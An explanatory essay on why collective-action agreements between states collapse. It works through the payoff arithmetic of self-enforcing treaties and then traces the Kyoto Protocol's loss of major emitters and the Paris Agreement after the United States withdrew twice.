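# Collective-action agreements that collapsed and why

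## What a collective-action agreement is and what keeps it in force

A collective-action agreement is a deal in which each party gives up something it would gain by acting alone, so that all of them do better than if none had held back. For example, two rival navies might agree to build fewer battleships, or many countries might agree to burn less coal. Companies can make such deals too, though most of the well-documented ones are between states. Rivals have made them for centuries, but not often. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since the earliest identifiable one in 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

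Collective-action agreements exist to solve collective-action problems. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines these as situations where everyone in a group is better off if all of them do something than if none do, but where their conflicting interests may still leave everyone with the worse result. Coordination problems are different. If two friends agree to meet at "the cathedral" but go to different ones, they lack information, and a phone call would fix the problem. In a collective-action problem, the parties can fail even with complete information.

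### The problem in numbers

Two rival states, A and B, can each limit their missiles or build as many as they like. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B can reason the same way. So both build, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the dilemma.

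With more parties, the temptation is to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. David Hume explained why size makes this worse in an eighteenth-century passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each can see that the whole project stops if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

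Within a country, the standard remedy is a contract that a court will enforce. Suppose a court fined any state that built missiles 3 points. Against a restrained rival, building would then yield 2 points, less than the 3 from restraint. Against a rival that built, it would yield −2, less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint would be the better choice in both cases, so the dilemma would be gone. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through a similar penalty in an analysis of environmental treaties and then explains why states cannot rely on one. An injured state can take the offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or to accept punishment if it loses.

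Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the agreement because it benefits from doing so. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) proposes that each party stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping is larger than the expected present value of continuing. In a later version with the same title, Telser (1987) specifies that the injured party has to judge for itself whether a violation has taken place, and that its only recourse is to end the agreement.

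Two states that deal with each other every year can keep an agreement in force by threatening to end it if either one breaks it. Ending the agreement is a real punishment if it would have been worth something for a long time. The threat would not work if the states met only once, because they would have no future benefits to lose.

### The four working parts

An agreement of this kind has an obligation, some monitoring, a response to a breach and exit terms.

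The obligation is what each party gives up. The political scientist James Fearon stresses in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that there are nearly always many ways to write it and that the parties rank them differently, so they fight over terms before any question of enforcement arises. Obligations also vary in depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) as how far a state has to depart from what it would have done without a treaty.

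Monitoring is gathering information about what a party does, and verification is using that information to judge whether the party complies. Inspections good enough to catch a cheat may also reveal military weaknesses, as Vaynman points out. The response is whatever the other parties do once they find a breach. Exit terms, usually found in a treaty's withdrawal clause, set out whether a party may lawfully leave and how much notice it must give.

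### When compliance pays

These parts fit together in a single inequality. It needs five quantities, all seen from the position of one party:

- C is its payoff per period under the agreement.
- N is its payoff per period without the agreement.
- T is its payoff in a period when it cheats and the others have not noticed. Cheating here means breaking the terms in secret while claiming to keep them.
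- p is the chance, per period, that the others catch it.
- d is the weight it puts on the next period compared with this one. At d = 0.9, a payoff next year counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff today.

One assumption does a lot of work: a detected breach ends the agreement for good. Game theorists call this threat the "grim trigger".

Now suppose the party considers cheating for one period and then going back to good behaviour.

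1. Cheating earns T this period instead of C, so the immediate gain is T − C.
2. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, the agreement carries on, and the party has lost nothing.
3. With probability p the others notice. From the next period onward the party gets N instead of C, a loss of C − N every period, for ever.
4. That stream of losses, seen from today, is worth (d + d² + d³ + …) × (C − N). The sum in the first bracket equals d/(1 − d).
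5. The expected loss is therefore p times d/(1 − d) times (C − N), and the party complies if this is at least as large as the gain.

In one line, the party complies if

**(dp / (1 − d)) × (C − N) ≥ T − C**

The same threshold applies to a party that plans to keep cheating until it is caught. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, gives a computer-checked proof of the inequality in slightly different notation.

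Dasdan also proves that where the grim trigger can't sustain permanent full cooperation, no other arrangement based on what all parties can see can do so either, provided the others can't push a cheat's payoff below N. So assuming a grim trigger favors the agreement. A milder response, such as a suspension for a year or two, would need a higher chance of detection, and real states often do respond mildly. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, as described by Downs and colleagues, who dispute their views, argue that retaliation is frequently more dangerous than the violation it answers. States can sometimes add trade sanctions or other penalties from outside the agreement, which would make the condition easier to meet. The proof leaves out these penalties, and it also leaves out false alarms, which could destroy an agreement that everybody was keeping.

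With d = 0.9 and the missile example's payoffs of C = 3, N = 1 and T = 5, d/(1 − d) is 9 and C − N is 2, so the left side is 18p. The right side is 2. Compliance is worthwhile if p is at least one in nine, or about 0.11.

Because the cheat would gain 2 once and lose a future worth 18, even a modest risk of discovery is enough to deter it. The economist Li Gan reaches a similar result in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) for a hypothetical pause in frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems) by the United States and China. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. But Gan cautions that a government that cheats anyway, at that threshold, gets away with it 68 percent of the time. The same caution applies to the missile example, since deterrence makes cheating a bad bet but still leaves it possible.

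Suppose N rises to 2.8 and everything else stays the same, perhaps because one state has grown richer and no longer minds an arms race very much. C − N shrinks to 0.2, the left side becomes 1.8p, and p would have to be at least 1.11 to meet the condition. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, even inspectors who caught every violation could not save this agreement, because the party no longer has enough to lose when they catch it.

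"Without fail" here means by the end of the period, but the speed of discovery matters too. Fearon bases the condition on time instead of chance, assuming that the others always discover the cheat after a delay. With the numbers above and N at 1, the deal holds if that delay is no longer than about six and a half periods. The limit falls to nine-tenths of a period at N = 2.8 and to less than a quarter of one at 2.95. Very quick detection could therefore sustain some deals that certain but slower detection would not, because it shortens the time in which the cheat profits. The longest delay that still deters cheating shrinks to zero as N approaches C.

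The budget for inspections also shrinks as N rises, which is when the agreement most needs better inspectors. Gan points out that no country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from having the agreement. In the missile example, that limit is 2 per period when N is 1, and 0.2 when N is 2.8.

Once N rises above C the question of cheating hardly arises. The party is better off with no agreement, and it can simply leave.

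### Which term each failure acts on

The table below changes one number at a time and gives the chance of detection that the condition then requires.

| Change to the example | What it might stand for | p needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original deal | 0.11 |
| T rises from 5 to 9 | A secret advantage becomes more valuable | 0.33 |
| d falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | A government stops counting on the future | 0.67 |
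| N rises from 1 to 2 | A party gets stronger and fears a race less | 0.22 |
| N rises to 2.8 | The same, further along | None is enough |
| N rises to 3.2 | A party does better alone | It leaves |

Secret cheating affects both p and T. If the activity is easy to hide, the real p may be below the threshold the payoffs require without the other parties knowing. T − C also grows with the depth of the obligation, since a party that gives up more has more to gain by taking it back. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. This is also why they distrust reports that states nearly always obey their treaties, since states can keep a clean record by promising little more than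 they were going to do anyway.

Shifts in the parties' relative power work mainly through N. Fearon treats the state that suffers less from having no agreement as the more powerful one on that issue, and shows that this state is less willing to keep a deal that favours the other side. A bargain that suited both parties when they signed it can therefore collapse, even if neither misbehaves, once one of them can do better without it.

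A high N also explains free riding, but here N is high from the first day. In the missile example, a party that leaves gets 1 because the other side starts building as well. A country outside a large climate treaty still benefits from its members' cuts, so its N may well be higher than C. In one simple model of identical countries that FAO presents, no more than three stay in, however many there are. The threat to end the agreement loses most of its force when the remaining members would rather continue without the free rider than give up.

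A lawful right to leave affects a party's choice between cheating and leaving, but does not by itself change any of the payoffs. A party that gives notice gets N rather than T, because it has told everyone what it is about to do. Leaving openly suits a party that no longer needs the agreement, while cheating appeals to one that still wants the others to hold back.

### Five meanings of collapse

People speak of an agreement collapsing when they mean any of five different outcomes.

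If a key party never joins, a treaty can still enter into force for everyone else with its rules unchanged, but it may lose much of its purpose.

A party may join and later withdraw openly. The INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up their intermediate-range missiles, ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, as PBS reports. One departure is enough to end an agreement between two parties, but usually not one with many members. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 international organisations from 1909 onward and found that a member's withdrawal does not, on average, raise the risk that the organisation dies, although a founding member's exit does. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, which surprised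 the researchers. Their case studies suggest that such departures sometimes provoke reform or bring the remaining members together.

An agreement can end without anyone deciding to leave it, if it reaches its end date and the parties fail to renew it. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired this way in 2026. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, by Masters and Baumgartner, attributes the loss to deep divisions between the two countries.

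When one party cheats secretly, the agreement still appears from the outside to be working. The cheater gets the payoff T, while the honest party keeps restraining itself and unknowingly gets 0.

The last outcome is the hollow agreement, which is still legally in force but no longer changes what the parties do. C has fallen to N, so nobody gains by staying and nobody has much reason to leave. Such cases may be more common than outright endings, judging by research on international organisations, which have been counted more carefully than treaties. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classifies about 52 percent of economic organisations since 1950 as alive and functioning, 10 percent as essentially dead and nearly 38 percent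 as "zombies", which Gray defines as operating without progress toward their mandates. These proportions may not apply to treaties, because many treaties have no staff with an interest in keeping them going.

Signed agreements, including those below, are also a selected group. Fearon argues that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so the hardest problems may never produce a treaty that could fail.

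| Agreement | Date agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington naval limits | 1922 | Open exit: Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Secret violation by the Soviet Union; still in force |
| ABM Treaty, on missile defences | 1972 | Open exit: United States, 2002 |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 1987 | Open exit: United States, 2019 |
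| Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases | 1997 | Key party never joined: United States. Hollow since its last targets ran out in 2020 |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 2010 | Expiry, 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, on climate change | 2015 | Open exit: United States, 2020, and again in 2026 after rejoining; still in force |

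## The Kyoto Protocol and the loss of the largest emitters

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. It grew out of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that listed the rich industrial countries, Russia and eastern Europe in Annex I and treated all other members as developing countries, including China, India and South Korea. In 1995 the members agreed in Berlin that the next treaty would place no new commitments on developing countries, so most of the world's people lived in countries that Kyoto did not limit. The countries that Kyoto later lost were all in Annex I.

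### Targets, trading and a penalty

Negotiators gave each of 38 countries a target for its average annual emissions from 2008 to 2012, set as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2013) lists targets of 92 percent for most of western Europe, 94 for Canada and Japan, 100 for Russia and 108 for Australia. The American target was 93. Together, the targets amounted to a cut of at least 5 percent.

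Canada's target of 94 percent gave it allowances equal to 94 percent of its base-year emissions for each of the five years. Each allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. A country with spare allowances could sell them. It could also carry them into the next period, as Carbon Market Watch's *Surplus decisions explained* (2013) describes. A country that was short could buy allowances or earn credits by paying for cuts in developing countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so trading let countries make cuts where they were cheapest.

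No government wanted to be the only one bound by the Kyoto Protocol, so the treaty would take effect only after 55 states had ratified it. Those states had to include developed countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Kyoto also had a penalty, which is unusual for an environmental treaty. After expert reviewers had checked the final year's figures, a country had 100 days to buy any allowances it still lacked. If it was still short, the compliance rules in UNFCCC (2005) deducted 1.3 times the shortfall from its allowances for the second period, so a country that overshot by 100 million tonnes would start that period 130 million tonnes down. The extra 30 percent works like interest of a little over 5 percent a year on tonnes borrowed for five years. The country also lost the right to sell allowances and had to submit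 a plan for returning to compliance.

A penalty can be deducted from a country's second-period target only if the country accepts one. Suppose that staying in the treaty is worth 10 to a country before any penalty, and that leaving is worth 7. The country would stay if the penalty were 2, because staying would still be worth 8, but it would leave if the penalty were 4, because staying would then be worth only 6. Nobody could collect a penalty above 3 from this country, however the rules were written, and a harsher penalty would only give it more reason to leave. A court's fine doesn't have this weakness, because an offender can't leave the court's jurisdiction by resigning from it.

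A country could also avoid the penalty without withdrawing. A country that expected a deduction would take part in negotiating the second-period targets, and it could hold out for one loose enough to offset the deduction. Because governments never agreed on a third period, a country that missed its second-period target would have had no later allowances to lose.

### The losses in order

| Country | Share of developed countries' CO₂, 1990 | First target (% of base year) | What it did |
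|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | 93 | Signed in 1998, rejected the treaty in 2001 |
| Russia | 17.4% | 100 | Refused a second target in December 2010 |
| Japan | 8.5% | 94 | Refused a second target in December 2010 |
| Canada | 3.3% | 94 | Gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later |
| New Zealand | 0.2% | 100 | Stayed a party but took no second Kyoto target |

US membership was in doubt before the treaty existed. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* (1997) records. The resolution, U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposed signing any agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American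 economy. The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. No text could have met both the senators' first condition and the promise made in Berlin. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway and never sent it to the Senate.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (White House, 13 March 2001). He objected that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The 80 percent evidently refers to population, since the exempt countries' share of emissions was much smaller at the time.

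After the United States withdrew, the remaining developed countries made up 63.9 percent of the group's 1990 emissions, and the treaty needed ratification by countries with at least 55 percent. Without Russia the total would have been 46.5 percent, so Russia could block the protocol by not ratifying it. Australia, with 2.1 percent, also stayed out until 2007, which gave Japan the same power. The 55 percent rule protected governments from acting alone, but it also gave the remaining large emitters considerable bargaining power. Finus (2008) notes in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* that various participants won concessions on their original targets before the treaty took effect. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

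The next losses came as governments argued over what should happen after 2012. Russia announced on 8 December 2010 that it would take no second-period target, and Japan did the same two days later. Both let their existing obligations expire, which broke no rules and did not require them to withdraw.

Canada had a harder problem. It ratified in 2002, but in 2008 it emitted about 735 million tonnes, 24 percent more than in 1990. Those figures imply a target of about 556 million tonnes a year, which Canada exceeded by nearly a third. If 2008 had been a typical year, the penalty would have been about 1.16 billion tonnes, or two years of Canada's allowance. At the lower emissions of 2009, a recession year, it would have been about 870 million tonnes.

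Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the country's withdrawal from Kyoto in December 2011. He said that staying would cost $14 billion and that a treaty without the two largest emitters, the United States and China, could not work. Kyoto had no fines, so the $14 billion can only have been the price of buying enough allowances to comply. A later estimate was about twenty times lower, which is plausible given how many unused allowances other countries held. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended and well before reviewers could have found Canada in breach.

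New Zealand remained a party but set its 2020 target under the 1992 convention. That was an early move towards pledge and review, where each country picks its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

The five countries in the table produced almost two-thirds of developed countries' 1990 emissions. Governments tried to penalize countries that refused a new target. According to the UNFCCC, their 2012 decisions in Doha allowed only countries with a new target to trade second-period allowances. This shut out Russia, which had 5.8 billion surplus allowances by Carbon Market Watch's estimate, but Russia still did not take on a new target. Buyers were scarce, so the right to sell was probably worth little. The Doha amendment needed 144 ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the second period ended.

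### A division that went out of date

In its resolution, the Senate predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake those of the OECD, the group of rich countries, as early as 2015, but they did so before 2010. China's emissions more than tripled between 1990 and 2009, and it passed the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. By the time Canada left, China and the United States produced about 41 percent of the world's emissions, and neither had a Kyoto target. Global emissions rose by 32 percent between 1990 and 2010, even though emissions fell in the countries with targets.

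There was a fair case for the original division, since developed countries had put most of the accumulated carbon dioxide into the atmosphere and could better afford to cut emissions. But the lists had no rule for moving a country from one to the other as it grew richer. Mexico and South Korea had both joined the OECD before the Kyoto conference but still counted as developing countries there. Moving up required an amendment and the country's own consent, and few governments wanted to give up an exemption. Belarus volunteered for a target, and the parties approved the amendment in 2006, but the UNFCCC still listed it as not in force more than six years later.

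China's growth made the treaty harder to defend each year, because the same cuts covered a shrinking share of world emissions while the members' competitors remained free to expand. Senators expected this growth, but most of it came after the Senate vote, so it does not explain why the United States stayed out.

### Why a large coalition unravels

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many countries could be expected to hold such an agreement together. He concluded that treaties can do little to improve on uncoordinated behaviour when many countries share the resource. FAO works through the simplest version of the model, which gives the limit of three members mentioned earlier.

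Suppose there are n identical countries. One of them cuts its emissions by q, and the cuts of all countries together add up to Q. Its payoff is

**bQ − cq²/2**

Every country gains b from each tonne that any country cuts. The country making the cut bears the cost alone, and each further tonne costs it more than the last. Suppose k of the countries form a coalition that does what is best for its members as a group.

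1. An outsider cuts until one more tonne would cost as much as that tonne is worth to it. This happens at q = b/c.
2. A member also counts the benefit to its partners, which makes each tonne worth kb. It cuts k times as much, q = kb/c.
3. Total cuts are therefore Q = (b/c)(k² + n − k).
4. Putting these into the payoff, and measuring in units of b²/c, a member gets n − k + k²/2 and an outsider gets k² + n − k − ½.
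5. A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition of k − 1. Its gain from leaving is its payoff there minus its payoff as a member, which simplifies to ½(k − 1)(k − 3).

A coalition holds only if that gain is zero or less, which requires (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This is true for k between 1 and 3, regardless of n, the number of countries in the world.

With n = 10 and b = c = 1, the payoffs are:

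| Members | Each member gets by staying | A member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If the fourth member leaves, it cuts 1 tonne instead of 4, and its costs fall by 7.5. The three remaining members respond by cutting 3 tonnes each instead of 4. Together with the leaver's own change, this reduces total cuts by 6 tonnes, which loses the leaver 6 in benefits and leaves it 1.5 better off. The others punish it by cutting less, but too mildly to deter it from leaving, because a harsher response would hurt them too.

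All ten countries together get 95 with no agreement, 143 with a stable coalition of three and 500 with full cooperation. The coalition captures about 12 percent of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, the share is about 0.1 percent.

Thirty-six countries took part fully in Kyoto, so the prediction of three members is wrong if taken literally. The predicted number depends on the shapes chosen for the cost and benefit curves, and FAO reports versions of the model in which anywhere from none to all of the countries join. The pessimistic conclusion depends less on these choices, because many countries sign only when full cooperation would gain them little over acting alone. Barrett reached the same conclusion with a repeated game, in which countries can punish one another over time but can't rely on a threat they would rather drop when the time came to carry it out. A grim trigger, which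 ends cooperation for good after one defection, is such a threat because the remaining countries would usually do better to repair the deal.

Finus distinguishes the incentive to stay out of an agreement from the incentive to join and then break it, and notes that models like this one assume members comply. That assumption fits Kyoto fairly well, because its biggest losses came from countries refusing to join or withdrawing. The model also assumes that each country acts as a single decision-maker, which fits Kyoto badly. An American administration signed the treaty after the Senate had already opposed it, and a Liberal government in Canada ratified it before a Conservative one abandoned it.

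### What could hold more countries in

A trade penalty on outsiders directly reduces what a country gains by staying out. In the ten-country example, a penalty of at least 1.5 keeps a fourth member in, while keeping all ten in requires 31.5. Unlike Kyoto's 1.3 rule, this penalty falls on the country that leaves. But members must be willing to impose it, and they lose trade when they do. Kyoto had no such measure, whereas the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries outside it.

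Payments between countries are of limited help in recruiting members. Suppose three members want to recruit a fourth, which gets 15.5 as an outsider. A coalition of four earns 56 in total, so the three could pay the newcomer 15.5 and split the remaining 40.5, getting 13.5 each instead of 11.5. But any of the original three could then leave and collect 15.5 itself. The payment works only if the payers have committed themselves to stay.

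Differences between countries leave more room for a deal, because a country that suffers badly from warming can pay one that can cut emissions cheaply. FAO notes that differences also make it easier to see who would join first. The donors still have a free-rider problem, since each would prefer the others to pay. When countries are unequal, one departure can also remove more than a third of the emissions the treaty was meant to cover.

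Kyoto did include a large payment, made through generous targets. Russia's emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so a target of 100 percent of 1990 levels gave it billions of allowances to sell without cutting anything. The United States would probably have been the biggest buyer, and the allowances lost much of their value when it left. Governments with surpluses still guarded them. Ukraine attached a note to its second-period target calling its unused allowances "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

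### A perfect record

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examined the final emissions and trading data for the 36 countries that took part in full and found that all of them complied. Nine had emitted more than their targets allowed but made up the difference with allowances and credits they bought, so no country incurred the 1.3 penalty. Canada, the one country heading for a large shortfall, had withdrawn before the final count.

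Whether this is a success depends on how hard the targets were. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a story about a school board member who supports cuts to music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra short of practice will choose easier pieces, and states can likewise choose easy treaties.

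Downs and colleagues criticise what they call the managerial school, whose scholars think that most violations come from unclear rules, weak administration or economic shocks, and that advice works better than punishment. Canada's case gives this view some support, because the provinces control much of the country's energy policy and Ottawa could not easily deliver what it had promised. But Canada could have bought allowances, as nine countries did, or stayed and accepted the penalty. It chose instead to leave as the time to meet those costs approached.

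The participants' targets appear to have been fairly easy to meet. According to Shishlov and colleagues, the participants beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. They attribute 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus in former communist countries whose emissions had fallen for reasons unrelated to climate policy. They also estimate that full participation by the United States and Canada would have reduced the margin by about 1 billion tonnes. They point out that neither removing the hot air nor including the two countries would alone have made the group miss its target. But if the two effects can simply be added, they total 3.2 billion tonnes, and the group would have missed its target by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year. The 2008 financial crisis also helped the participants.

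The targets may still have reduced emissions, because a country could have beaten its target easily and still have emitted less than it would have without one. Countries that accepted targets may also have been inclined to cut emissions already. To account for this, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto commitments, reasoning that joining the court shows a willingness to join treaties but does not itself affect emissions. They found that commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent. Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019) compares participants' emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the treaty, and also finds a reduction of about 7 percent. Christian Almer and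 Ralph Winkler used a related method on individual large emitters in 2017 and found little sign of any effect.

So Downs and colleagues are right that the compliance record is poor evidence of Kyoto's strength, though the treaty may well have had a modest effect. Its benefit to the climate could be smaller than the 7 percent figure suggests. Aichele and Felbermayr also counted the emissions from producing the goods each country consumed, including imports, and found no reduction by that measure. If they are right, some of the members' emissions moved to countries outside the treaty, which also benefited from the members' restraint.

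## The Paris Agreement after the United States withdrew

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. It uses a system called pledge and review, in which countries set their own emissions targets and face no penalties for missing them, whereas Kyoto's targets were binding. Developing countries also submit pledges, so China and India have taken part from the start. The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, has now withdrawn twice. Kyoto never recovered from losing the United States, and it is not yet clear whether the looser Paris design will hold up better.

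### The five-year cycle

The parties share a goal, which is to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. No formula divides the work among them. Instead, they repeat a cycle:

1. Each party files a pledge, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The UN climate secretariat enters it in a public registry.
2. Every two years, the party submits a transparency report on its emissions and progress. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026.
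3. Every five years, the parties hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the shared goal. They finished the first one in Dubai in 2023, where they agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. The second ends in 2028.
4. Each party files a new pledge, which should take account of the stocktake and go further than its last one. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025.

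Under the Paris Agreement, no one rejects a country's pledge for being too small. The stocktake assesses only the collective effort, so it does not grade individual governments. Pressure has to come from publicity, since even a government that wants to promise very little must do so publicly every five years, alongside all the others.

### Which duties bind

The legal force of each provision in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* depends mostly on its verb. "Shall" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "will" an expectation.

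| What a party does | Wording | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Files a pledge, and a new one every five years | "shall" | Yes |
| Supplies the information needed to understand the pledge | "shall" | Yes |
| Pursues policies aimed at achieving the pledge | "shall" | Yes, but only the pursuit |
| Makes each pledge go further than the last | "will" | An expectation |
| Sets an economy-wide target, if it is a developed country | "should" | No |
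| Achieves the pledge | "intends to achieve" | No |

A country that promised a 40 percent cut in emissions and achieved only 10 percent would not have broken the Paris Agreement's rules, as long as it reported properly and had policies aimed at the target. A country that filed nothing would be in breach, but the compliance committee cannot punish it. Countries may revise their pledges at any time to make them more ambitious, and no article expressly forbids weakening them.

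### Two exits, and a third under way

Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal three years after the agreement enters into force for that party. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives the notice, or later if the party prefers. The party doesn't have to give a reason.

No country could leave the agreement until November 2020, four years after it entered into force. According to *Q&A* (2026), from the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, the first Trump administration gave notice in November 2019 and the United States left a year later, the day after the election that Joe Biden won. Biden acted to rejoin on his first day in office. By the dates in 21st Century Chronicle, the country was outside the agreement for 107 days.

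| Step | Notice given | Took or takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Exit from the 1992 climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The three-year wait restarted when the United States rejoined and ended in February 2024, so only the one-year notice period remained when Trump took office again in January 2025. The UN's formal notification, *United States of America* (2025), records that his administration gave notice within a week.

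The withdrawal in the last row of the table may matter most. In January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. No country had announced its withdrawal from the convention before. A second notification, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives the departure date as 27 February 2027, so the country is still formally a member.

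Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention, wait 90 days, then join Paris and wait another 30. That wait is short, but the Senate could be a serious obstacle. Barack Obama joined Paris without a Senate vote. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that Obama argued the agreement placed no binding obligations on the United States. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a non-profit, gives a different reason: Paris elaborates the convention, which the Senate had unanimously approved in 1992. If that approval lapses when the United States leaves, rejoining the convention would need a two-thirds Senate vote, which looks far out of reach today.

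Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent lapses. Jean Galbraith of the University of Pennsylvania argues that it still stands and that a president could rely on it to rejoin. Sue Biniaz, one of the lawyers who shaped the Paris text, finds this persuasive. Oona Hathaway of Yale also sees a strong case, and points out that presidents have left and rejoined the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without asking Congress again. Gerrard cautions that no court has tested the theory. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who studies the negotiations, thinks a new Senate vote is necessary and that there is "no way back now". In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether a president acting alone could leave a treaty, treating it as a political question. If judges treated rejoining the same way, a president who filed the papers without a new vote might well succeed.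 But other governments would know that the membership rested on a disputed argument and that the next president could end it with a year's notice.

The departure changes little in the short run because the United States had already stopped taking part. It reported no emissions data in 2025, stopped paying and sent no delegation to that year's meetings. But the loss of its reports weakens monitoring. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO told Carbon Brief that outsiders can estimate American carbon dioxide emissions closely as long as the government keeps publishing energy data, but that emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate.

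### Membership and pledges

No other state has followed the United States out of the agreement. ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* noted in January 2026 that the United States was the only country ever to have left, and VOVWORLD's *US to withdraw from climate deal on Jan. 27, 2026, says UN* lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only others outside. Membership is almost intact, at 194 parties, but this is limited evidence of commitment, since staying in places almost no burden on a country that has lost interest.

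Filing a pledge takes a little more effort, and parties have done worse at it. Most missed the February 2025 deadline. By the end of September, only 64 new pledges had been filed, covering about a third of global emissions, according to the website of that year's conference in Brazil (COP30, 2025). By 9 November, 113 parties had filed (Mongabay India, 2025). The increase apparently came partly from the EU, whose single pledge also counts for its 27 members. A year later the number was 163, or about 84 percent of parties, according to an early draft of a text for the 2026 conference, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (UNFCCC, 2026).

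Filing a national climate plan is one of the few things the agreement obliges a party to do. Most parties missed the February 2025 deadline and faced no penalty. The American withdrawal was probably not the main reason, since the United States gave notice only about two weeks before the deadline, although Trump's election the previous November may have persuaded some governments to wait. The United States had filed its own plan on time, in December 2024, while Biden was still president.

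The contents of the pledges are less encouraging than their number. In November 2025, the UN estimated that they would bring global emissions in 2035 to about 12 percent below the 2019 level. The October 2026 estimate, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, was 6 percent, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 percent. Most of the drop between the two estimates could come from the loss of Biden's pledge to cut American emissions by at least 61 percent from their 2005 level, rather than from other countries weakening their pledges. Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025) pointed out that the 2025 reports still counted Biden's pledge. If both estimates treat land use in the same way, they differ by about 3.3 billion tonnes a year.

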